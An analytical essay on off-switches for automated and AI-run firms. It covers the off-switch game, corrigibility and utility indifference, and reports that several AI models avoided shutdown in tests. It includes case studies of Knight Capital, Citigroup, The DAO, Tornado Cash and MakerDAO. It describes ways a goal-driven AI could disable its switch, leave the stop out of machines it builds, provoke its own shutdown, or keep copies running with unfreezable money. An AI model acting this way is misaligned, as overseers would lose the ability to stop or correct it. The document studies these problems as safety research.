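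Giving people more information can make the assistant wait for them less often. In another version of the example, when the person learns the computer's exact version number, the best joint result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant waits less often. Partial messages between the two can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues find that if the assistant can pass on everything it sees, it loses nothing by always waiting. An AI system running a company sees thousands of prices, messages and contracts an hour, so the owner would be judging summaries, and the proof that waiting is always best would no longer apply.

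### A system that counts only output

All of these machines share the human's goal, even when they disagree about how to reach it, but a production-maximising system might not. Suppose the furniture maker's system counts 10 units of output from the second factory whether or not the factory is good for the owner. If the system waits for an owner who judges perfectly, she approves 60% of the time, so its expected output is 6 units. If it disables the switch, its expected output is 10. Her judgement has no value to the system because whether the factory is good for her doesn't affect its score. Waiting would be as good as disabling the switch only if she always approved, and so never used the switch.

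Putting the switch out of the system's reach lowers the expected score from trying to disable it, without changing the system's goal. If a failed attempt leads to a shutdown and a score of zero, the expected score is 10 times the chance of success. When that chance is below 60%, the system does better by waiting. Guards and locks are therefore useful even against a machine with the wrong goal, though a more capable machine would be more likely to get past them.

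*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the underlying objection that the off-switch game assumes a machine already trying to serve a human, and that building one is a hard unsolved problem. Making a machine uncertain is not a substitute for solving it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had raised the difficulty in *Corrigibility*, a year before the game appeared. They imagine a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure only about how to reach its goal, and the mistake is in the goal itself.

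A programming error could have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in CIRL, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. The robot has a one-in-ten chance of running with a wrong sign in its goal. In half of those cases it ignores an order to shut down and the human loses 50. That averages out to a loss of 2.5, when the most she can ever gain is 2. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the stop command without weighing it up, she can expect to gain 0.9. Carey argues for the hard-coded stop because engineers can check one small piece of code much more thoroughly than everything a machine believes about human wishes. But the benefit disappears if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the command would reach it.

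Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that each of seven recent models failed to comply with shutdown requests in at least one scenario.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that neither the experiments nor the theory yet shows that people would struggle to stop an AI system about to cause a catastrophe. One theorem he examines, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, shows that under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying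 on would be harmful, and an agent with any regard for people's wishes also has a reason to comply.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorem covers every capable machine. It is less reassuring about the furniture maker's system, which by assumption has no such regard. The disagreement is therefore about what goals training produces. A system trained on human writing may well learn that people expect a machine to stop when told, but it might lose some of that if it is then tuned for years on quarterly output.

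### Making a machine indifferent to its switch

A different approach is to leave the machine's goal alone and remove any advantage in avoiding shutdown. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the first such proposal, according to the LessWrong entry *utility indifference*, though his original version did not work. Soares and colleagues then set out the shutdown problem as five requirements for a machine's goal:

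1. It should make the machine shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It should give the machine no reason to prevent the press.
3. It should give the machine no reason to cause the press.
4. It should make the machine pass on the same obedience to any new machines or programs it builds.
5. Otherwise, it should make the machine pursue its normal task.

The obvious method is to reward the machine for shutting down on command, but the reward must equal what the machine would have received by running, and must keep matching it as the business prospers or declines. If the machine expects a reward of 10 from running and 4 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it expects 15 from shutting down, it gains by provoking them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

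Indifference does this by adding a correction to the machine's shutdown score after a press. The correction is the expected score from running minus the expected score from shutting down. In the example it is 6, which raises the 4 to 10. If business booms and running would be worth 50, the correction rises to 46. The machine obeys the button and won't sacrifice any of its score to change the chance that someone presses it.

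Unfortunately, the system also won't give up any output to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for cranes at the new factory, and making the cranes obey the stop command would reduce output by 0.1 units. Without that feature, a shutdown would score −1,000 instead of 4. But the correction grows to cover the whole loss. The system's expected score is 10 with the feature and 10.1 without it, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the feature out. A company that expands by building new machines could lose its off-switch this way without any attack.

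The method also gives a machine a reason to have its own button pressed when things go badly. Suppose the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the machine's expected score when the button is unpressed rises to 10, and the correction gives it 10 on tails too. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". A company's system with the same flaw might arrange to be shut down whenever sales disappoint.

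They didn't claim to have a solution, and they pointed out that even "shut down" is hard to define for a machine in the middle of a construction project. Stopping its cranes at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling what it has begun might take days.

A later paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), describes agents that provably meet all five requirements, but also gives a case in which such an agent is less open to correction than people would want. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks a machine's aims so that a lower one cannot outweigh a higher one. Deferring to the human comes first, followed by keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round such a machine always waits for the human, even if the two have different information.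 Over longer periods, the chance of a violation has an upper limit, provided that the machine has learned its aims accurately enough. The proof does not cover a machine that has since been hacked, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily altered program will ever break the rules.

### What a switch costs the firm that installs it

A machine that always waits for a person's answer works more slowly. If a furniture maker's system asked the owner about every order, the company would lose much of the speed that made automation worthwhile. Critch's fictional directors gave up their meetings to avoid this kind of delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for designers. A designer can make a machine more willing to wait by making it less sure of what customers want than the evidence justifies, but the machine then serves them less well. This loss grows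 with the number of actions the machine can choose from, and a system that runs a company has many.

Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax. His example is a training method that teaches agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one. In a simple game, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button whenever more time means more coins. The specially trained agent is equally likely to play for two steps or five, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. It is easier to stop but collects fewer coins than the ordinary agent, with no upper limit on the difference.

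The tax applies to changes in what the machine pursues. A plain off-switch, such as a control that cancels the system's passwords and bank card, is much cheaper, and a firm will often find it worth installing for its own sake. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the furniture maker's system makes a mistake, such as ordering far too much timber, that would cost the firm 50. Stopping the system would cost 10 in lost sales. A switch then saves 40 in one year out of ten, or 4 a year on average, and the firm will install it if it costs less than 4 a year.

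The calculation would give the same result if the firm never intended to press the switch to benefit outsiders, so an installed switch is weak evidence of how the owner will behave when the harm falls outside the company.

### Why the owner might not press it

Suppose now that the system would obey the switch at once. The factory is polluting a river and will do 100 of harm if it carries on, mostly to people downstream. The firm would bear only 5 of that, through damage to its reputation and a few refunds, while stopping would cost it 10. A firm that considers only its own accounts therefore does not press the switch, even though, for everyone taken together, pressing it would prevent 100 of harm at a cost of 10. The owner's calculation and the production-maximising system's are both flawed because they leave out what happens to other people.

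Different rules would change either the share of the harm that the firm bears or the cost of stopping.

| Change | Harm the firm bears | Cost of stopping | Does it press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | No |
| Liability for all the harm, and every claim succeeds | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| The same liability, but only 4% of claims succeed | 8.8 | 10 | No |
| The same liability, but the firm has only 8 to lose | 8 | 10 | No |
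| Insurance pays 6 of the cost of stopping | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Insurance pays 4 of the harm the firm bears | 1 | 10 | No |
| A rival stops if, and only if, the firm does | 5 | 3 | Yes |

Liability works here if slightly more than 5% of claims succeed. That may be harder than it sounds, because the people downstream have to find out what happened, trace it to one factory and sue, and a court may take years. Fines for failing to stop, like those some lawmakers have proposed, would mean that victims didn't each have to sue, but somebody would still have to detect the failure. Neither liability nor fines work well against a firm with few assets, since it can lose no more than it has. An automated company that rents its computers and leases its premises might own very little that a court could take.

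Insurance can make a firm more or less likely to use its off-switch. A policy that covers lost sales during a safety stop makes stopping cheaper, while one that covers damage claims makes carrying on cheaper. An insurer facing large claims would have its own reason to insist on a stop, and could refuse to pay if the firm had ignored an alarm.

The last row assumes that stopping costs the firm 10, of which 7 is business lost to a rival. If both firms stop, the rival can't take that business, and the cost falls to 3. But this requires the rival to stop only if the firm does. If the rival will stay stopped whatever the firm does, the firm could keep running and take the rival's customers, and giving them up brings the cost of stopping back to 10. A public promise to halt would therefore achieve little unless each firm could check on the other and restart if the other cheated.

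These figures treat the harm as certain. If there is only a one-in-two chance that the alarm is real, the original firm expects to bear 2.5 and has even less reason to press the switch. A firm liable for all the harm expects to bear 50 and should still stop if it has to choose once and for all. But it may be able to wait a day while it investigates whether the alarm is real. If the harm builds up at 5 a day, waiting has an expected cost of 7.5, made up of 2.5 in harm and 5 from the one-in-two chance of paying 10 to stop afterwards. Stopping immediately costs 10, so even this firm should wait. If the harm builds up at 20 a day, the expected cost of waiting rises to 15, and the firm should stop immediately.

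An automatic stop would spare the owner this decision, but the same incentives affect which limits the owner sets. Left to itself, the furniture maker would limit its timber spending long before it limited what it discharges into the river.

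## Knight Capital, 2012: an automated trader with no automatic stop

Even a firm that cares only about its own finances should want to limit its losses. Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, had not done so for one of its main trading systems. On 1 August 2012 a software fault made it buy and sell billions of dollars of shares in about 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and was far simpler than an AI agent, but it traded without human approval and faster than anyone could follow.

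The fullest public account of the accident is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### The code left on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, had a counter that automatically stopped the small orders once they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of SMARS, which meant that Power Peg would send small orders endlessly if anyone switched it back on. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

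In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. Over several days, technicians copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers, but one technician missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

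At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. That server turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

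Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the 33 Account, which held them, also collected trades from other sources. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so all seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

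By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

### Limits that could not block an order

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and fully in force by the end of November 2011, already required brokers such as Knight to have controls that blocked orders exceeding a pre-set capital limit, and orders that were clearly erroneous or duplicates. Knight had several controls, but none could do this for orders leaving SMARS.

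| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached SMARS | The fault was inside SMARS, and no control compared what left it with what had entered |
| A cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived early for the opening auction, as all 212 had |
| A $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders |
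| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders still waiting to trade, and no limit for the whole firm could block orders |
| A risk-monitoring screen called PMON | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| A technology team | It had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. If that limit had been able to block orders, the accident might have cost Knight very little.

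Staff noticed early that something was wrong, and they could also have disconnected SMARS by hand. The SEC found that they lacked instructions for doing so, but it did not establish whether anyone proposed disconnecting it sooner or held back because of what a halt would cost.

### Why Knight had not built an automatic stop

The SEC found that when Knight's compliance staff assessed its controls in 2011, they mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, which explains part of the failure. They concluded that Knight complied with the rule, and the chief executive believed the same when he signed the annual certificate in March 2012.

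Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks ran a weekend disaster drill with test data, then mistakenly kept using the data when real trading opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Lack of technical skill probably does not explain why Knight had no automatic stop. The SEC wrote in its order that one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but it did not state whether this shutdown existed in August 2012. Power Peg also had a working stop until 2005.

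The rest is inference. If someone at Knight had put the chance of such an accident at one in a thousand each year, preventing it would have been worth about $460,000 a year, probably more than the cost of linking a limit to the router. But the reviews never listed this kind of failure, so Knight had no identified risk to put a value on. Fear of false alarms may also have mattered, since SMARS carried about 1% of US share trading and a mistaken halt would have sent customers to rival brokers. No finding shows that anyone at Knight weighed that cost.

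The accident weakens the argument that firms will build off-switches to protect their own money. SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher made a similar argument in 2014, when the SEC adopted new technology rules for exchanges. Treasury & Risk (2014) reported him as saying that exchanges already had good reason to prevent failures, since "No exchange wants to mishandle an IPO" (a company's first public sale of shares). Knight also had good reason to avoid losing $460 million, but that had not led it to look for the gap.

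Knight stayed independent for less than a year after the accident. Within a week, investors put in $400 million in return for most of its shares, and in July 2013 it merged with GETCO, a rival trading firm. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident had cost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

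### The switches that followed, and who can use them

Four American exchange operators responded within weeks. In September 2012 they promised to watch for unusually high trading volumes from their members and to install kill switches, possibly to head off stricter regulation, according to Markets Media.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2014) describes Nasdaq's automatic stop. A trading firm sets a limit on its exposure for the day. Nasdaq emails the firm when its trades reach 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. If the trades exceed the limit, Nasdaq cancels the firm's open orders, except some in imminent auctions, and refuses new ones. To resume, the firm must explain to Nasdaq's staff what happened and why it is safe to continue.

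The switch is free but optional, so it would have helped Knight only if the firm had chosen to use it. The firm sets its own limit and can change it during the day, and the limit counts only trades on Nasdaq. The filing describes the limit as "net" without defining the term. If purchases of one stock can offset sales of another, Knight's positions would have counted as about $350 million, not $6.65 billion.

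Since January 2018, the EU financial markets law MiFID II has required any firm that trades by algorithm to have an off-switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The text, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires the firm to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, information that Knight's staff needed and did not have. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), clarifies that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, though the firm does not need one button for everything.

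Cancelling unfilled orders does not undo completed trades. Knight's router also kept sending new orders, so staff would have had to cut off the router as well.

Exchanges in Europe must be able to suspend a member's access under the rules on *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. An exchange can do this on its own initiative or when certain others ask, so an outsider can stop a firm that has not noticed its own fault.

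Market-wide trading halts are older than any of these. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, and a fall in share prices triggers them automatically.

| Off-switch | What it stops | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's kill switch | One firm's orders on Nasdaq | The exchange's software, at a limit the firm has set |
| MiFID II kill function | One firm's unfilled orders on any or all exchanges | The firm |
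| Suspension by a European exchange | One member's access to that exchange | The exchange, or the member, its clearing firm, the clearing house (if its rules allow) or the regulator by request |
| US market-wide halt | All US share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | A fall in the S&P 500 index of 7% or 13% (15 minutes) or 20% (rest of the day) |

The market-wide halts have worked. The index fell by 7% on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The halts would not have stopped Knight, because its purchases and sales nearly balanced and the index hardly moved.

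People have also stopped a single faulty program by hand. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes an incident at Citigroup's London trading arm in May 2021. At 14:27 an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one stock. Citigroup's IT support team got approval from a trading desk and manually cancelled the original order, which stopped the new orders by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. That would take about half an hour at a steady 600 a second, so the fault had probably been running for some ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

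The cause was much like Knight's. In January 2021 Citigroup had asked its programmers to turn off some duplicate checks. Because of a software bug, the change also turned off the control against repeated orders, along with checks on volume and price. Citigroup's monitoring staff noticed nothing, because they relied on warnings from the control that was now off.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale, May 2022

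A year later the same firm made a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

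At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the rest, which were soft blocks, without scrolling down. One of the soft blocks warned that the value of the whole order was unavailable because market data was missing. A second window then showed the correct value of what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

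| Stage | Value stopped | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The order as typed | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading system rejected on arrival | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| The trader cancels at 09:10:30 | Everything unsold | None, but $1.4 billion already sold |

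Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. The damage was also smaller because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The people who monitored trading did not stop anything. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team did not receive most of its alerts because its software had filtered them out. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

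The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The selling lasted nearly 14 minutes, and about ten of those passed before the trader noticed, so a faster off-switch would have shortened it by a few minutes at most. Neither regulator penalised Citigroup for lacking a way to cancel its orders.

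A hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. The bank had also weakened a control that suspended sales of a stock when its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the pandemic market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

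Citigroup had been told about such weaknesses repeatedly. The PRA criticised the bank's controls every year from 2018 to 2021, and in August 2020 the bank's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, which was more than it had lost on the trades.

Regulators have since tried to make warnings harder to dismiss. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that a limit a trader can override does not count as a hard block. It recommends making traders do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as entering the order again. It also says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. General practice may have improved. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic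 trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it reviewed had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, though at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for those controls.

### Why trading is an easy place for an off-switch

A trading firm can measure its exposure in dollars, using prices that change from second to second. Most of the loss from a runaway program falls on the firm itself, usually within minutes. Stopping also does relatively little harm, because customers can send their orders to another broker. A firm can therefore set a dollar limit in advance and have software stop trading when the firm reaches it. After losing money, Citigroup took only 11 days to give its London desk the limit on whole orders that New York had used for nine years.

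Outsiders' losses are harder to build into such a limit, even in trading. Knight's orders moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. A limit on Knight's own positions would have protected the investors who got worse prices, but only because the same trades caused both their losses and Knight's.

With slow harm to other people, such as the furniture factory's pollution of the river, that link can disappear, and a limit on the firm's own losses may never be reached. The harm is also harder to trace to its source. Citigroup had an electronic record of every order, yet as European share prices fell, its monitoring staff called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause while their own firm was selling by mistake. People living downstream of forty factories would have no such record, and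 the damage might take years to appear.

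## The DAO, Tornado Cash and MakerDAO: organisations run by code

Knight Capital had no automatic stop on its router because nobody there had thought through that kind of failure, whereas the makers of some blockchain services chose not to build an off-switch and told customers so.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money, and it runs whenever someone sends it a valid request. Thousands of computers run the same program and compare the results, so switching off one of them doesn't stop it. People who own a DAO's tokens vote on what its contracts should do, usually with one vote per token, and the contracts carry out the decision. Some contracts have a key that lets whoever holds it change or pause the program. If the makers leave the key out or destroy it, the program runs as written for as long as the blockchain does.

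A contract can attract customers by having no key that lets someone pause or rewrite it. Anyone who can pause a service can lock people out of their own money, and anyone who can rewrite it can usually take that money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing because its managers had been able to spend it. A contract without a key prevents that kind of theft but also prevents repairs, so its customers rely on the programmers having made no serious mistake.

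### The DAO, 2016

The first large DAO was called The DAO. Slock.it, a German start-up, designed it as an investment fund whose token holders would choose which projects to fund. According to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, The DAO raised about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. That was worth about $150 million at the time and was roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

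By late May people were worried about flaws in the code, and three researchers publicly called for a moratorium, but nobody had a control that could impose one. The DAO's "curators" could refuse to approve a project for payment, but they could not freeze the fund. Token holders could change the program only by a vote, after at least two weeks of debate. On 17 June an unknown attacker began moving ether out, which anyone could see on the public ledger. The attacker soon had 3.6 million ether, almost a third of what The DAO had raised.

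The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether right away, which left time to recover it. The attacker had moved it into a new fund of a kind that any departing member could set up. The program locked such funds for their first 27 days, and its voting rules added more time after that. The lock was meant to give new funds time to organise, not to prevent theft. While it lasted, volunteers moved the rest of The DAO's ether to safety.

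Ethereum's developers first proposed an update that would make the network's computers refuse any transaction from the locked fund. They dropped it in late June, after other programmers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. The alternative was a hard fork, a change to the ledger's rules that takes effect only for the computers that adopt it. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft began, most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that moved the stolen ether to a recovery address. LexBlog notes that token holders who adopted the fork could exchange their tokens for ether and avoid any loss.

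### Was it right to rewrite the ledger?

Supporters of the fork argued that thousands of people had been robbed and that returning the money would harm nobody except the thief, who had not yet been able to spend it. They were also concerned about security, because Ethereum planned to give holders of ether a say in validating the ledger in proportion to their holdings, and the attacker would have held more than 4% of the total.

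Opponents replied that investors had accepted terms under which the code was final, and that the attacker had only done what the code allowed. Investors had indeed accepted those terms, but few could have understood them to cover a mistake that the programmers themselves had missed. The opponents' stronger argument was that if developers would reverse one transaction, governments and large investors would ask them to reverse others. Some of the people promoting the fork also had money in The DAO. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

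People who rejected the fork kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether. So nobody ever stopped the program; most of its users moved to a copy of the ledger on which the theft had been reversed.

The fear about precedent has not come true so far. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a piece of code that hundreds of digital wallets relied on, which locked up about 514,000 ether. A proposal to release it failed. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and some people in the industry called for another rewrite of the ledger. Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation explained that this would not work because the Bybit thieves could move their ether at once, whereas the DAO's had sat in one place for a month. He added that exchanges and lending services had by then built so much on the ledger that undoing one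 theft would also undo many honest transactions. The community's off-switch of 2016 depended on a waiting period and a small economy, and neither is likely to be present in a theft today.

### Tornado Cash, 2020 to 2025

Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Some people use it for privacy and some to hide stolen money. In May 2020, after a public ceremony with more than 1,000 volunteers, its developers gave up control of its main contracts. From then on nobody, including the developers, could change, pause or remove the contracts.

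In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Sanctions usually work by obliging somebody to act, as when a bank freezes an account, but nobody could freeze Tornado Cash's contracts. The Treasury could only act through the businesses around them. The website went down, a code-hosting company removed the project's files, and firms that relay transactions to the blockchain blocked requests. Use of the service fell sharply, but anyone with enough technical skill, including North Korea's hackers, could still use it.

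Six users sued. Their case concerned only the Tornado Cash contracts that nobody could change, not those its developers could change, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains. The users lost at first, but a federal appeal court unanimously reversed that decision on 26 November 2024, according to Jones Day's *Immutable Code Is Not Property* (2024).

The 1977 sanctions law allows the government to block foreign property. The judges gave "property" its ordinary meaning of something a person can own. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the contracts fell outside this meaning because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury's own definition also included contracts and services, but BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were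 Unlawful* (2024) reports that the court found an unchangeable smart contract to be neither. It is not an agreement, because there is no second party to agree with, and it is not a service, because nobody is performing one. The judges accepted that criminals used the mixer, but said that Congress would have to update the law.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a trial judge barred it from enforcing them. Prosecutors have had more success against the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of laundering and breaking sanctions. The convictions did not stop the contracts from running, though they may discourage other programmers from giving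 up their keys.

A company run by AI could not put all of itself beyond reach in this way, although the DAOs in Critch's story come close. Blockchains are far too slow and expensive to run a large AI model, so the model would have to run on ordinary computers, whose owner could switch them off. But if the company kept its money in contracts like these, no bank or court could freeze it, and a second copy of the AI with the right passwords could keep spending after somebody had stopped the first.

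### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

MakerDAO, which renamed itself Sky in 2024, by contrast built an off-switch for its whole system. It issues dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, to borrowers who lock up other cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on the rules.

Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* describes how the switch worked. MKR holders who wanted to shut the system down deposited their tokens in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module. Once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown, and holders of dai could then claim the assets behind it. The module was meant for use against a critical bug or a hostile takeover of the votes. If one buyer acquired enough MKR to vote to take the borrowers' assets, a minority of the other holders could shut the system down first. They had time because votes took effect only after a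 compulsory delay, usually of a day or more.

Trying to use the switch was expensive because the module destroyed each deposit immediately, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Depositors could only hope that the other holders would later vote to compensate them.

MakerDAO raised the threshold repeatedly.

| Date | MKR needed for a shutdown | Share of the first million MKR issued |
|---|---|---|
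| At launch | 50,000 | 5% |
| By May 2022 | 100,000 | 10% |
| From May 2022 | 150,000 | 15% |
| By November 2024 | 300,000 | 30% |
| From late 2024 | 500,000 | 50% |
| From May 2025 | Infinite | Out of reach |

The first figure comes from an early version of the manual, also called *Emergency Shutdown*. MakerDAO raised the threshold mainly because the switch itself could be attacked. *G&R #163 Snippet*, the notes of a governance call in October 2021, records a worry that somebody could bet on a fall in the price of MKR and then shut the system down to cause one. Others on the call thought 150,000 was too high, because honest holders might not be able to gather that much in time and nobody knew how many tokens had been lost for good. Holders voted on raising the threshold that month and again in January 2022. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter*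 (2022) raised it to 150,000 in May.

A research note from about June 2022, *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, calculates whether a speculator could profit from triggering a shutdown. It assumes that MKR costs $1,500 and would fall to $75 after a shutdown, and that the speculator can borrow at most 110,000 MKR. Selling the borrowed tokens before the shutdown and buying them back afterwards would earn $156.75 million. Destroying the 150,000 MKR needed to trigger the shutdown would cost $225 million, so the speculator would lose $68.25 million. With the earlier threshold of 100,000, the speculator would make a profit of $6.75 million, and with the original 50,000, $81.75 million. The case for a higher threshold was sound, although a 95% fall is an assumption generous to the speculator, since the system could restart and destroying so many tokens might even push the price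 up.

The later changes came with less explanation. The increase from 300,000 to 500,000 was one of thirteen items in Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024), which gives no reason for it. Anyone who could gather that much, half of all MKR, could almost certainly have won an ordinary vote, so the module had by then stopped protecting minorities. Sky (2025) proposed disabling the module by setting the threshold "to infinity". This was one of eleven steps in replacing MKR with a new voting token, SKY, and the proposal again gave no separate argument for it. MakerDAO's *Legacy Executive Proposals* lists the change as passed on 16 May 2025 and carried out three days later. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* checked the software for the change but did not cover the economic effects of losing the shutdown module.

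### Why nobody pressed it

No one ever triggered the module. A shutdown would have closed the existing contracts, though anyone could have launched a new copy of the system. Those contracts were still issuing dai when the threshold for triggering the module was raised to infinity.

MakerDAO had two obvious occasions to use its emergency shutdown, and used it on neither. In March 2020 the price of ether fell by almost half in a day, which left some dai without enough backing. MakerDAO's *Governance Polls* stated that no emergency shutdown was planned, and the organisation changed its settings and sold new MKR to cover the gap. In March 2023 much of dai's backing was in USDC, another dollar token. USDC briefly fell below one dollar when Silicon Valley Bank failed, and dai fell with it. MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) proposed cutting one limit on new dai issued against USDC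 from 950 million to 250 million. Dai recovered both times, so MakerDAO was probably right not to shut down.

MakerDAO did once deliberately shut down a whole system. In May 2020 it closed the original version of dai, which accepted only ether as collateral, on a date set in advance by a vote. The replacement had been running for six months, so customers could switch to it. That made the shutdown more like the end of Credit Suisse, whose customers moved to UBS, than an emergency stop.

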